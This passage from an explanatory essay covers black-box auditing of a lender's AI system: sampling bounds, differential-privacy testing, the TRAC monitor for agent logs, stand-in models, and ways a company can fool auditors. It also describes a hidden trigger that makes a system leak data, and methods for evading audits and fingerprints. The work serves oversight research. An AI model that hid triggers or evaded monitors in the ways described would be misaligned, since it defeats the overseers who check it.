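Suppose the system discloses data on one application in a million. A lender that receives ten million applications a year would expose about ten people annually. A test of 1,000 applications would miss the problem 99.9% of the time, and a test of a million would still miss it 37% of the time. The regulator would need about three million applications to have a 95% chance of seeing a disclosure.

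The 3/*N* limit applies only to the distribution the regulator sampled from. If no application is more than *k* times as common in real traffic as in the test, the real violation rate is at most *k* times the test rate, and the limit becomes 3*k*/*N*. If real applicants send something the test could never include, such as applications in a language the regulator left out, *k* is infinite and the test gives no limit.

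A hidden trigger is an extreme case of the same problem. Suppose exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ possible ways to fill in the form's forty yes/no boxes makes the system disclose a bank statement. A million random applications will almost certainly miss it. The regulator then correctly concludes that at most about three random applications in a million cause a disclosure. But someone who knows the trigger can submit it every time, which makes it 2⁴⁰ times as common as in the test. The limit 3*k*/*N* is then about 3.3 million, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

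### How many applicants the approval gap needs

Sampling suits the rate rule better, because the rule is itself about frequencies. Suppose the regulator draws *n* applicants at random from each of two groups and submits their applications. If a group's true approval rate is *a*, the measured rate has variance *a*(1 − *a*)/*n*, which is at most 1/(4*n*). The variances of the two rates add, so the measured gap has a variance of at most 1/(2*n*). In about 95% of samples, the measured gap is within 1.96 standard deviations of the true one. The margin of error *m* is therefore at most

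> *m* = 1.96/√(2*n*), which gives *n* = 1.96²/(2*m*²) ≈ 1.92/*m*².

| Margin of error | Applicants needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 769 |
| 2 percentage points | 4,802 |
| 1 percentage point | 19,208 |

The lender's rule allows a gap of up to five points. Suppose the regulator measures a gap of three. With 769 applicants per group, the true gap could plausibly be as large as eight points, so the regulator can't tell whether the lender complies. With 19,208 applicants per group, the plausible range is two to four points, and the lender passes.

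The required sample grows quickly as the true gap approaches the limit. To clear a lender whose gap is 4.9 points, the regulator needs a margin below 0.1 points, which takes about 1.9 million applicants per group. If the gap is exactly five points, the lender complies, but no sample size can reliably show it.

However, the sample size doesn't depend on how many applications are possible or how the system works inside. So once every application is sure to get an answer, the rate rule is often the easiest of the four to audit, provided the regulator can draw a representative sample of each group.

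### A privacy rule that no number of queries can test

The trouble near the five-point limit goes away if the regulator may give either verdict in borderline cases. Computer scientists call this relaxed task property testing. A property tester must, with probability at least 2/3, accept a system that has the property and reject one that is far from having it. It may give either verdict on systems in between. Repeating the test enough times and taking the majority verdict makes errors as rare as the regulator likes.

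Some behavioural properties are untestable even by this standard. Suppose the lender publishes statistics about its applicants and adds random noise to protect them. Pure differential privacy requires that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for every two databases *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and every set *E* of possible outputs,

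> Pr[output on *D* is in *E*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[output on *D′* is in *E*].

A small *ε* means strong privacy. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) prove that no tester for this property can work with a finite number of queries.

The proof compares two programs that nearly always print the same ordinary result but occasionally print a rare one. Choose a large number *A*. The probabilities of the rare result are:

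| | On database *D* | On database *D′* |
|---|---|---|
| Private program | *e*^(−*A*−*ε*) | *e*^(−*A*) |
| Program that breaks the rule | *e*^(−*A*−*ε*) | *e*^(−2*A*) |

For the private program, the two probabilities differ by a factor of *e*^*ε*, which the rule allows. For the other program, they differ by a factor of *e*^(*A*−*ε*), which we can make as large as we like by increasing *A*. With *A* = 20 and *ε* = 0.1, this factor is about 440 million, yet the rare result appears at most about twice in a billion runs. A tester that makes a million queries will almost always see only ordinary results from both programs, so it can't tell them apart. If the tester is allowed more queries, we can choose a larger *A* so that it still can't.

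*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) shows that no black-box procedure can confirm violations of pure differential privacy, so even a one-sided test is impossible. This makes the privacy rule harder to enforce from outside than the lender's "never" rule.

A weaker rule, approximate differential privacy, allows a failure with probability *δ*. A regulator can test for it, but to keep the error no larger than *δ*, the number of queries for each database must grow at least as fast as 1/*δ*². Gilbert and McMillan give 10⁻⁸ as a typical *δ*, which means about 10¹⁶ queries.

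The company can make testing easier by stating the probability of each output. The regulator doesn't have to trust these probabilities, since the tester may reject a program if its description is inaccurate. If every output has at least some minimum probability, even pure differential privacy becomes testable. But Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying privacy is at least as hard as breaking it, so a guarantee that takes few queries to verify is a weak one. If *r* queries per database are enough to verify a guarantee, then for any program that falls far enough short of it, *r* outputs are enough to tell some pair of neighbouring databases apart.

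### Checking the logs of a language model

The regulator could examine logs of what applicants sent and how the system replied, instead of writing its own test questions. If the logs are genuine and complete, the regulator needn't guess what applicants will ask. *“Black-Box” Probabilistic Verification* (Younes, 2004) studies a checker that has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Anyone using it must trust whoever supplied the runs to have chosen a representative set. They also can't choose the error rate in advance, and some recordings may stop before the outcome is clear.

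Alamdari and colleagues developed TRAC, a method for checking language models against rules about the order of events. Someone first writes the rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A labeller, which can be a language model, then marks which relevant events happened at each step of the log. An ordinary program uses these labels to rewrite the rule into whatever the rest of the log still has to satisfy. For example, if the rule is "eventually pick up the package and later put it down", the remaining rule after a pick-up is "eventually put it down".

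After each step, TRAC outputs "satisfied", "violated" or "not violated or satisfied yet". Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are perfect, a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is never wrong, whatever happens next. One disclosure produces "violated" for the lender's "never" rule. But if new applications can always arrive, the rule "every applicant eventually gets an answer" will stay at "not violated or satisfied yet" forever.

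The researchers tested TRAC on logs of AI agents that delivered packages, cooked meals and ran science experiments in text-based simulations. TRAC detected violations more accurately than language models that judged the logs directly, even when its labeller was a small model, Qwen-7B, and the judges were much larger. Giving the judges correct labels did not reliably help them, which suggests that they had trouble reasoning about the order of events rather than recognizing them.

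A separate experiment tested whether models could tell if one event eventually followed another in artificial logs. Smaller models began to fail when the events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly chance as the gap grew. The best models handled this simple rule well but got worse over longer gaps when the rule was more complex. None of the models could use outside tools, and the judges in the first experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the models of late 2026. A current model that could write and run a checking program might do much better.

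The labels are TRAC's main weakness. Labellers were right 87% to 99% of the time in the cooking and science simulations, but only 77% to 79% of the time in the delivery simulation. The proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct assumes that the labels are correct. The lender's labeller would have to recognize every way of disclosing an applicant's data, including paraphrases and hints, and if it missed one, TRAC would miss the violation.

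Alamdari and colleagues also used TRAC to prevent violations while agents were working. It sampled possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation within the next three steps. If the risk was high, it chose the safest of five outputs, reminded the agent of the rule, or handed the step to a model instructed only to obey the rules. For every agent in every simulation, at least one of these interventions reduced violations without much loss in task performance, though some violations still occurred. The monitor has to be able to change the agent's inputs or outputs, so in practice the lender would have to run it.

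## What can an approximate model of the system settle?

A regulator without access to the lender's system may still have an approximation of it. The lender could supply last year's version, a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, or a distilled copy, which is a smaller model trained to reproduce the larger one's outputs. The regulator could also use the answers it has collected to train its own imitation or to infer a finite-state machine, as black-box checking does. It can inspect the internals of any of these stand-ins, run them millions of times and apply verification tools to them. But the rule applies to the deployed system, so a verdict on a stand-in is useful only if the regulator knows how much the two can differ.

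### Verdicts with a margin

Suppose the lender's system gives every application a score from 0 to 1, and the comparison rule now limits scores instead of decisions, so swapping the protected attribute must not change the score by more than 0.10. The regulator has a copy of the system and knows that the copy's score is within 0.02 of the system's score on every possible application.

Let *f* be the real system and *g* the copy, and let *x* and *x′* be two applications that differ only in the protected attribute. Each of the copy's scores may be off by 0.02, and the two errors may go in opposite directions, so

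> |[*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)] − [*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x′*)]| ≤ 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04.

The regulator finds the largest difference that any pair produces on the copy. The largest difference on the real system is then within 0.04 of it:

| Largest difference on the copy | Largest difference on the real system | Verdict against a limit of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.09 | The lender complies |
| 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 | Undecided |
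| 0.15 | 0.11 to 0.19 | The lender breaks the rule |

If the copy has an error of *τ* and the limit is *L*, a largest difference of *L* − 2*τ* or less on the copy proves compliance, and a difference above *L* + 2*τ* proves a violation. If *τ* were more than 0.05 here, no result on the copy could prove compliance.

More computation on the copy would not settle the middle case, because a compliant system and a noncompliant one could both lie within 0.02 of the copy. The copy can still spare the regulator most of the questions it would otherwise have to put to the real system. Any pair that differs by 0.06 or less on the copy is within the limit on the real system, so the regulator needs to submit only the remaining pairs. If the copy leaves 400 pairs in doubt, 800 questions through a faithful interface settle whether the system follows the rule for all possible applications.

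*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same argument to pruned networks, which are made smaller by removing parts. The rule being checked is that small changes to an input must not change its classification. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of its closest rival. Suppose each of the pruned network's scores stays within *τ* of the original's on every permitted input. Then the original follows the rule if the pruned network's margin is above 2*τ* on all of those inputs, and violates it if that margin is −2*τ* or less on any of them.

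Yes/no decisions need a margin too. Suppose the lender approves every score of at least 0.50. An applicant who scores 0.51 on the copy might score 0.49 on the real system and be refused. The original rule requires both applications in a pair to get the same decision, so the regulator can clear a pair if both copy scores are at least 0.52 or both are below 0.48. If either score falls in between, the regulator cannot settle the pair without querying the real system.

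### Where an error bound can come from

Someone has to establish the 0.02 figure. *QEBVerif* (2022) describes a tool that proves a limit on how far the outputs of a neural network and its quantized version can differ, for every input in a chosen region. The tool needs both networks, so a regulator that could run it would already have the original, though the regulator might still prefer to verify the quantized copy if that is easier.

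Even the original weights may only approximate the deployed system, because computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In a common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes to 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and change their classifications in one computing environment. All the verifiers they tested missed this, because those tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Szász and colleagues designed these networks to mislead, so the result doesn't show how much ordinary networks vary between machines. But a regulator that runs the lender's weights on its own hardware can't assume that the error is negligible.

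Checks on whether rounding has changed the task are also limited. Boche and colleagues prove that if a task on real numbers is not computable, no algorithm can always tell which quantized values represent the original faithfully. If the lender with the 30,000-euro income limit rounds incomes to the nearest euro, an income of 29,999.70 euros becomes 30,000 and is approved when it should be refused. For an income of exactly 30,000, rounding changes nothing. No algorithm can always tell exactly 30,000 from values very slightly below it, so none can always detect whether rounding has changed the decision, or classify every income correctly.

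This theorem does not contradict *QEBVerif*, which compares two programs, because the theorem concerns an ideal task that no program performs perfectly.

### Close on average, far off somewhere

The error of an imitation trained on answers is usually reported as an average, and the margin argument doesn't work with averages. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a network on 1,000 points of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, about a seventh of the limit the lender's regulator needs, but its error at the worst point was 0.19.

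They also prove that for some networks, no way of choosing the questions avoids this. One example is networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units, and no weight above 2 in size. By their formula, a method that reconstructs every such network to within 0.02 everywhere needs at least about 10¹⁴⁰ questions. Such a network can give almost the same score everywhere except in one tiny region, where the score jumps. Until a question lands in that region, the answers are the same as those of a network without the jump. Achieving a small *average* error takes far fewer questions, because a jump in a tiny region barely affects the average.

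The theorem assumes that the regulator knows only the network's layout and a limit on its weights. Berner and colleagues note that further knowledge can make the problem easy. For example, 100 answers would determine the lender's score exactly if it were a polynomial in one variable of degree below 100.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a related result about AI agents with finite limits. A safe agent and an unsafe one can give identical answers when the number of calls is below a threshold that grows exponentially with one of those limits. An imitation built only from those answers would be the same for both agents, so it would be wrong about at least one of them. Likewise, an imitation built from 15 of the 16 answers on the short loan form must include a guess for the last one.

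In practice, imitations can be very accurate on average. GPT-6 Astra, the AI auditor that Liu and Yang tested on stroke models, also wrote formulas that imitated those models, using only their answers. The formulas had a median of 128 terms and accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs. They were least accurate for neural networks, where the average error was large enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into about 57%. That difference of about 0.07 is more than three times the lender's 0.02, and some errors were larger.

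An approximate model can also have a high average score without preserving what made the original distinctive. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found that simple imitations could closely match a neural network's predictions yet lose its accuracy advantage over simpler models. Several of the imitations predicted real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### What 99.99% agreement settles

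Now suppose the copy makes the same decision as the real system on 99.99% of applications. For the rate rule, this may be all the regulator needs. If the two disagree on a share *e*₁ of applicants in one group and *e*₂ in the other, each group's approval rate is off by at most that share. The approval gap is therefore off by at most

> *e*₁ + *e*₂.

If the groups are equally large, this sum is at most 0.02 percentage points. But if one group makes up only 1% of applicants, all the disagreements could fall in that group. The copy would then disagree with the system on 1% of the group's members, and the gap could be off by one percentage point. The regulator should therefore ask for the disagreement rate in each group as well as the overall rate.

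The 99.99% also depends on whose applications were tested. *P2NIA* (2025) proves that if the share of applicants with some combination of features can differ by up to *α* between the test population and the real one, a measured approval gap can be wrong by *α*. Suppose the lender's system treats two groups alike, except that it approves every self-employed applicant in one group and none in the other. The approval gap then equals the share of self-employed applicants. If they make up 2% of the test population and 10% of real applicants, the regulator measures a gap of two points and passes a lender whose real gap is ten points. An agreement rate can shift between populations in the same way.

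Building an imitation may not save the regulator any questions either. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes training one language model to imitate another that detects abusive language. The imitation reliably estimated the difference in accuracy between groups only after about 500 to 750 questions. The researchers therefore used it to choose varied test questions and measured the real model itself. Measuring the lender's approval gap directly, to within five points, takes about that many applicants per group.

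A copy that agrees with the real system on 99.99% of possible applications cannot settle whether the system follows the never rule. On the form with forty yes/no boxes, the remaining 0.01% is about 110 million applications. The real system could disclose a bank statement on any of these even if the copy never does. The real system could also follow the rule even if the copy discloses a statement, because that disclosure might be one of the copy's errors.

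The exact comparison rule has the same problem, since a single mismatched pair breaks it. For this rule, though, the agreement rate limits how common violations can be. Each disagreement affects only one pair, so if the copy has no mismatched pairs, at most 0.02% of the real system's pairs are mismatched.

### A violation can be tested, but a proof can't be moved

If the copy discloses a bank statement when given some application, the regulator can submit that application to the real system, as in black-box checking. If the real system also discloses a bank statement, that proves the violation, however the regulator found the application.

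Leads need checking because some are false. In Liu and Yang's audits, 15% of the reported problems that a program could check did not appear in the audited model. Confirming a lead can take more than one question. For example, if the copy breaks the rate rule, the regulator has to draw a new sample of applicants and measure the real system's approval gap.

A proof that the copy never discloses anything covers every possible application, but a short list of questions cannot confirm that the proof also applies to the real system. For that, the regulator needs to know how the two systems are related.

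Angius and Primiero, in *Copying Safety and Liveness Properties of Computational Artefacts*, sort copies of software by which of the original's behaviours they have. An exact copy has all of them and no others, an inexact copy has all of them and some extra, and an approximate copy has only some of them. Only exact copies are sure to preserve both rules that something must never happen and rules that something must eventually happen. One of their examples is the software of a microwave oven, which must never emit microwaves while the door is open. An inexact copy could do everything the original does but also have a sequence in which it cooks with the door open.

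A regulator has to reason in the opposite direction, from the copy to the original. Rival (2025), in *Traces Properties*, gives the basic result: if a system with more behaviours satisfies a rule about individual runs, so does a system with fewer. The possibilities for never and eventual rules are:

| The stand-in has | If it obeys the rule | If it breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the real system's behaviours | The real system obeys | The real system breaks it |
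| All of them, and perhaps others | The real system obeys | Unsettled |
| Only some of them, and no others | Unsettled | The real system breaks it |
| Some of them, and some of its own | Unsettled | Unsettled |

A learned imitation normally belongs in the last row. The margin argument works because it moves the copy up to the second row. For each application, the regulator considers every score within 0.02 of the copy's, a range that always includes the real system's score. If every combination of these scores obeys the rule, the real system must obey it too.

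Auditing a distilled copy gives only indirect evidence about the larger model because, as Redwood Research's *Incriminating misaligned AI models* points out, a fault in the larger model may or may not carry over to the smaller one.

Machine-learning systems rarely have exact copies, so Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems*, define four grades of trustworthy copy, according to how many of the original's outputs a copy preserves and how similar the outputs are. In their example, a bank trains a credit-scoring model, trains a second one on the same data with different settings, and retrains the first on data from a local branch. They treat the new models as copies of the original. Their method starts from an original whose behaviour is known, so it suits a regulator that has audited one version and wants to assess the next.

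They also study copies of copies. These need care when applying the margin argument, because if the first copy is within 0.02 of the original and the second is within 0.02 of the first, the second may be off by up to 0.04.

### When the lender updates the system

An earlier version of the system is an approximate model of the current one. If the regulator measured an approval gap of three points last year, and the update changed the decision for at most 1% of applicants in each group, the gap is now at most five points and the lender still complies. Without such a limit on the change, the regulator can't conclude anything certain about this year's system from last year's result.

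*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies how to plan for honest updates, not for a company that deliberately replaces its system after an audit. The owner gives the auditor a random sample of inputs with the system's outputs, and announces what class of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the approval gap and looks for models in that class with the same gap. The auditor has to find one such model in a weak audit and all of them in a strong audit.

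The number of samples a weak audit needs depends on how many different patterns of treating the two groups the new class can produce. Ajarra and Basu measure this with what they call the SP dimension. A weak audit is possible exactly when this dimension is finite. It is never larger than the corresponding measure for learning a model, so auditing the gap can be easier than reconstructing the system. They tested the method on data about criminal defendants and school students, with a simple statistical model as the original and a small neural network or a random forest as the update. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 percentage points for the defendants and 0.8 for the students.

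Ajarra and Basu contrast this with an earlier proposal to make an updated model repeat its predecessor's answers on the audit set. If that set is large enough to reconstruct the model, the requirement rules out almost any real change. Their own approach gives the owner more freedom but preserves only the approval gap. Two systems with the same gap can approve largely different people, and one of them can leak bank statements, so the lender's regulator would have to check the other three rules again after an update.

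### Measuring closeness through the interface

These arguments all need evidence that the stand-in is close to the deployed system, and that evidence often comes from the company. In Ajarra and Basu's method, the owner supplies the labelled sample and announces the update. If the lender gives the regulator a copy and says its error is at most 0.02, every verdict based on the margin depends on that statement. A proof from a tool like *QEBVerif* removes doubt about the arithmetic, but it compares the copy with the network the lender supplied as the original, which may not be the deployed one.

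The regulator can try to measure how closely the copy matches the lender's system. Suppose it submits 30,000 random applications through its test account and the copy makes the same decision every time. By the 3/*N* calculation for clean random tests, the regulator can say with 95% confidence that the two agree on at least 99.99% of such applications. But the test covers only the system behind the test account, so if the lender uses a different system for real applicants, the matches are no evidence about that one. An imitation that the regulator trained through the same account would pass just as easily, because the answers used to train it and the answers used to test it came from the same source.

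## What can an audit show if the company controls the answers?

If the lender controls what the regulator's test account returns, it can connect the account to the system that decides on real loans or to any other program. Unless the regulator can assume something about how the program behind the account is related to the real system, it cannot conclude anything about the real system from the answers.

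### Why no transcript is enough

This follows from the indistinguishability principle. Let *S* be a possible deployed system that obeys the rule, *T* one that breaks it, and *I* the program that answers the regulator. If the lender may combine any such program with any deployed system, the regulator has to consider both (*I*, *S*) and (*I*, *T*). The audit record depends only on *I* and the regulator's questions, so both pairs produce the same record. The rule holds for one pair and fails for the other, so no verdict method is right about both.

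> If any interface can go with any deployed system, no transcript settles a rule that some possible deployed systems obey and others break.

The argument works for every program *I*, so it covers every transcript the regulator could collect, even one that contains an answer to every possible question. Neither reading the code of *I* nor randomizing the verdict helps.

Strictly speaking, the regulator can't even confirm a violation, because the lender might have faked it. But the lender has little reason to make itself look worse. If the regulator assumes that the lender never fakes violations, then any violation it sees is real, though a clean record is still no evidence of compliance.

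### Assumptions that make the answers informative

Audits become informative again if something ties the answers to the deployed system. There are several ways to do this, each with its own assumption:

| What the regulator does | What it has to assume |
|---|---|
| Applies through the public website like a customer | The lender can't recognize its applications |
| Repeats old questions later, to check that the answers haven't changed | The answers were genuine the first time |
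| Compares the answers with cases whose correct decisions it knows | The lender doesn't know what the regulator knows, and an honest system would get most of these cases right |
| Hides a few test cases among its questions | The lender can't pick them out, and the regulator knows how the deployed system decides them |
| Hides which answers it will read | The list of possible questions represents real applicants, and something else would expose false answers |
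| Pools results with other auditors | Enough of the auditors are honest, and the lender answers them as it answers customers |

Applying as an ordinary customer is the simplest method, but regulators can't always use it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) notes that current practice requires auditors to notify a platform before they audit it. A regulator that needs thousands of loan decisions would also have to invent thousands of believable applicants. A cryptographic proof would show more directly which model produced the answers, but it needs the company's cooperation.

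### If the lender can change its system after the audit

Suppose the lender answers truthfully during the audit and may then replace its system. The regulator can repeat its old questions at any time, so the new system has to answer those the same way, but it can differ from the old one on any other question.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, ask what an audit can guarantee in this situation. The regulator knows a class *H* of models that the lender might use. After it has asked the questions in the audit set *A*, the lender may switch from its model *h* to any model in

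> *H*(*h*, *A*) = {*h′* in *H* : *h′*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x* in *A*}.

An estimate of the approval gap is *ε*-manipulation-proof if it is within *ε* of the true gap for every model in this set. An ordinary estimate only has to be accurate for the model that was running during the audit.

Suppose the lender refuses everyone in one group, and the regulator wants to know the approval rate among a million applicants in the other. This example is adapted from Yan and Zhang. With 24 random questions, the regulator can estimate the rate to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. But if the lender refuses all 24 and, after the audit, approves everyone the regulator didn't ask about, the rate jumps from zero to almost 100%. To guarantee an estimate within 25 points whatever the lender does later, the regulator has to ask about at least half a million applicants.

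The same example shows why the regulator should choose its questions at random. If it follows a fixed plan, a system could refuse exactly the applicants in the plan and approve everyone else. A fixed plan would need half a million questions to guarantee an estimate within 25 points, even if the lender never changed its system.

The regulator can ask fewer questions if it knows more about the lender's model. If the model is a weighted sum of *d* features with a cut-off, and the distribution of applicants is well-behaved, the regulator can learn it almost completely with a number of questions roughly proportional to *d*. Yan and Zhang also describe the best possible fixed strategy for any finite class of models. At each step, the regulator asks the question whose less helpful answer would leave the fewest further questions. However, they prove that even roughly estimating how many questions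 this strategy needs is intractable, under a standard assumption that the 3-SAT algorithms known as of October 2026 do not contradict.

These guarantees hold only if the lender answered truthfully. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, methods that choose questions this way assume consistent answers and so do not address manipulation.

### When no question is better than another

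For very flexible models, choosing questions cleverly gains nothing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove this for models that can fit any set of answers. They measure the range of approval gaps that the lender could switch to after the audit. The gap is one group's approval rate minus the other's, so it lies between −1 and 1, and the range can be at most 2 wide. If the regulator has audited a share *s*₁ of one group and *s*₂ of the other, then

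> width of the range = 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂).

The lender can approve or refuse anyone the regulator didn't ask about, so the first group's approval rate can vary by 1 − *s*₁ and the second group's by 1 − *s*₂. The gap between the two rates can therefore vary by 2 − *s*₁ − *s*₂.

Suppose the 16 possible applications on the loan form, eight from each group, are equally common, and the regulator asks about 15 of them. That covers all of one group and 7/8 of the other, so the width is 2 − (1 + 7/8) = 1/8, and the gap could still change by 12.5 percentage points. If the regulator asks about a tenth of each group, the width is 2 − (1/10 + 1/10) = 1.8.

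The formula depends only on the share of each group that the regulator audited, so it doesn't matter which applicants the regulator picked or whether it used earlier answers to choose them. A random sample with the same shares does equally well. The theorem also applies when the regulator knows nothing about the lender's type of model, because the regulator then has to allow for every possible model.

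Real models usually can't fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues also study a toy model that memorizes its decisions on some applicants and refuses all the others. With 1,000 applicants and room to memorize 500 decisions, even the best choice of 300 questions leaves a range about 1 wide. For an audit of 100 applicants, the best choice of questions is no better than a random one once the model can memorize more than 70% of the decisions.

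They then tested four types of model: linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small trees. They tried 500 settings on data about school grades, criminal defendants and incomes, and audited 10% of each dataset. They measured a model's capacity by how well it could fit random labels. Models with higher capacity left a wider range of gaps possible. On the grades and income data, the range came close to the maximum of 2.

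Ordinary companies may be easier to audit than this suggests. The settings with the best accuracy on new data mostly had low capacity, and on the income and defendant data the range they left was close to zero. But a company could use a model that is hard to audit without losing much accuracy, because in most cases the hardest settings to audit lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

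### How large a gap can open after an audit

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room a limited audit leaves. They count the decisions that the lender could reverse to widen the gap in favour of one group. These are the refusals in the favoured group and the approvals in the other group. Let *N* be their total, *B* the number of cases the auditor can check and *s*ₘₐₓ the size of the larger group. However the auditor chooses its cases, the lender can increase the gap by at least

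> (*N* − *B*)/*s*ₘₐₓ,

or by zero if *B* is larger than *N*.

Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, and suppose the lender approves 500 in each, so there is no gap. It could widen the gap by reversing 500 refusals in the first group and 500 approvals in the second, so *N* = 1,000. If the auditor checks 400 cases, the formula gives

> (1,000 − 400)/1,000 = 0.6.

Suppose the auditor uses all 400 checks on refusals in the first group. The lender can still reverse the other 100 refusals, which raises that group's approval rate to 60%. It can also reverse all 500 approvals in the second group, which lowers that group's rate to zero. The lender passed the audit with no gap between the groups' approval rates and now has a gap of 60 percentage points, without having changed any audited answer.

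Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the auditor knows which group the lender will favour. If the lender could favour either, the auditor has to guard against both, and no choice of 400 cases keeps the possible gap below 0.8. A random sample of 200 cases from each group, half of them approved, limits the gap to 0.8, which matches the formula of Godinot and colleagues. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.05, the auditor would have to check 1,900 of the 2,000 cases.

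The bound assumes that the lender's model can reproduce any set of decisions. Verma and colleagues also looked for the most biased logistic regression or small neural network that agreed with the audited answers, and these models could deviate much less than the bound allows. On the data about criminal defendants, a logistic regression could hardly deviate once the auditor had checked about 50 cases. The audit therefore guarantees much more if the regulator can establish that the lender uses a simple model, but the answers alone don't establish this.

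The regulator could also try to detect whether the lender has replaced its model. *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box*, a draft doctoral thesis by Godinot, studies fingerprints, sets of questions designed to tell whether two systems are the same model. Most published fingerprints did no better than a simple baseline that the thesis introduces. Fingerprints also work only if the replacement answers the questions, and a lender that controls the interface could keep the old model running to answer the regulator.

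### When the company chooses the sample or the model

A company can also mislead an auditor with genuine answers if it chooses which ones to disclose. Suppose the lender approves 60% of one group and 40% of another. Some US rules divide the lower rate by the higher and treat a result below 0.8 as a warning sign. The lender's ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67. But it could disclose 100 decisions from each group, with 56 approvals in the first and 45 in the second, which would give a ratio just above 0.8.

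The sample would be hard to recognize as unusual. In a random sample of 100, an approval rate of 60% or 40% has a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, so each group's sampled rate is only about one standard deviation from its true rate. In a sample of 10,000 per group, the same differences would be at least eight standard deviations, and anyone with the full records would easily see the manipulation.

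Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study this problem in general. They find the distribution closest to the company's real data that satisfies the fairness rule, then check whether statistical tests can distinguish a sample drawn from it from a random sample of the real data. Some manipulated samples pass these tests. The tests also require a supervisor with access to the full dataset, because an auditor with only the disclosed sample has nothing to compare it with. A regulator that can get the full list of applications can avoid the problem by drawing its own sample.

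The choice of model raises a similar problem. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of manipulation by developers who don't want to be caught lying in their documentation. The first is editing a model's weights by hand after training. An auditor with the code and training data can discover this, but one who can only ask questions can't. The second is training many models and presenting a favourable one without disclosing the search. Most levels of disclosure don't reveal the search. Even an auditor who retrains the model from the same code and data will get the model the company selected and learn nothing about the ones it discarded.

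### How few answers a company has to change

Now drop the assumption that the answers were ever genuine. A useful way to measure the problem is to count how many answers the company would have to falsify to pass. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, do this for approval gaps. Let *d* be the gap in the true answers, *ε* the largest gap allowed and *n*ₘᵢₙ the size of the smaller group in the audit set. One changed answer moves one group's approval rate, and so the gap, by at most 1/*n*ₘᵢₙ. The company therefore has to change at least

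> (|*d*| − *ε*) · *n*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up.

Suppose the regulator submits 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the true gap is one percentage point over the limit. The company can hide the excess by changing two answers (0.01 × 200 = 2). With 769 applicants per group and a true gap of eight points against a limit of five, 24 changed answers out of 1,538 are enough. Larger samples make the estimate more precise, but for a given excess, the share of answers the company has to falsify hardly changes.

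### Hiding known cases among the questions

The regulator can look for falsified answers by including a few cases for which it already knows the deployed system's decision, perhaps because a real applicant has shared it. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. Suppose the audit set has *n* questions, *k* of them canaries, and the company changes *m* answers. Let *q* be the probability that the company fails to recognize a given canary. The chance that at least one changed answer falls on a canary is about

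> 1 − (1 − *q* · *m*/*n*)^*k*.

When the company changes 2 answers out of 400 and *q* is 0.8, five canaries detect the manipulation 2% of the time, and fifty detect it 18% of the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the formula gives about 750 canaries, more than the audit has questions. Canaries are much better at detecting large manipulations than small ones. If the company changes 40 answers instead of 2, fifty canaries detect it 98% of the time.

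Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get the known answers from the company's public interface or from people paid to label the cases. Only the public interface shows what the deployed system decides. If the labellers think an applicant deserves a loan and the system refuses it, the refusal may be an ordinary error rather than an attempt to deceive the auditor.

### What the regulator knows and the lender doesn't

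Garcia Bourrée and colleagues study an auditor that knows the correct answers to many cases but not how the deployed system decides them. The lender's regulator, for example, might have records showing which past borrowers repaid. The regulator doesn't expect the lender to be right every time, so it accepts any set of answers with few enough errors as plausible. The lender's answers must also be fair.

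This works only if the lender doesn't know which plausibility test the regulator uses. A lender that knows can choose answers that pass both the plausibility test and the fairness test. Such answers exist whenever the audit is worth doing, because if no plausible system could be fair, the regulator would already know that the lender breaks the rule. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that regulators must not rely on public datasets to detect manipulation.

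Secrecy isn't always enough for the regulator to detect manipulation. To calculate the chance of detection, the researchers treat answers as points in space and assume that every plausible system is equally likely. Let *τ* be the largest distance from the correct answers that the regulator tolerates, and *δ* the distance from the correct answers to the nearest fair set of answers. The chance of detection depends on *δ*/*τ* and on the number of questions. If *δ* = *τ*, the regulator always detects the manipulation. If *δ* = 0, the correct answers are perfectly fair, and the regulator never detects the manipulation. This is because making the answers fairer also brings them closer to the correct ones.

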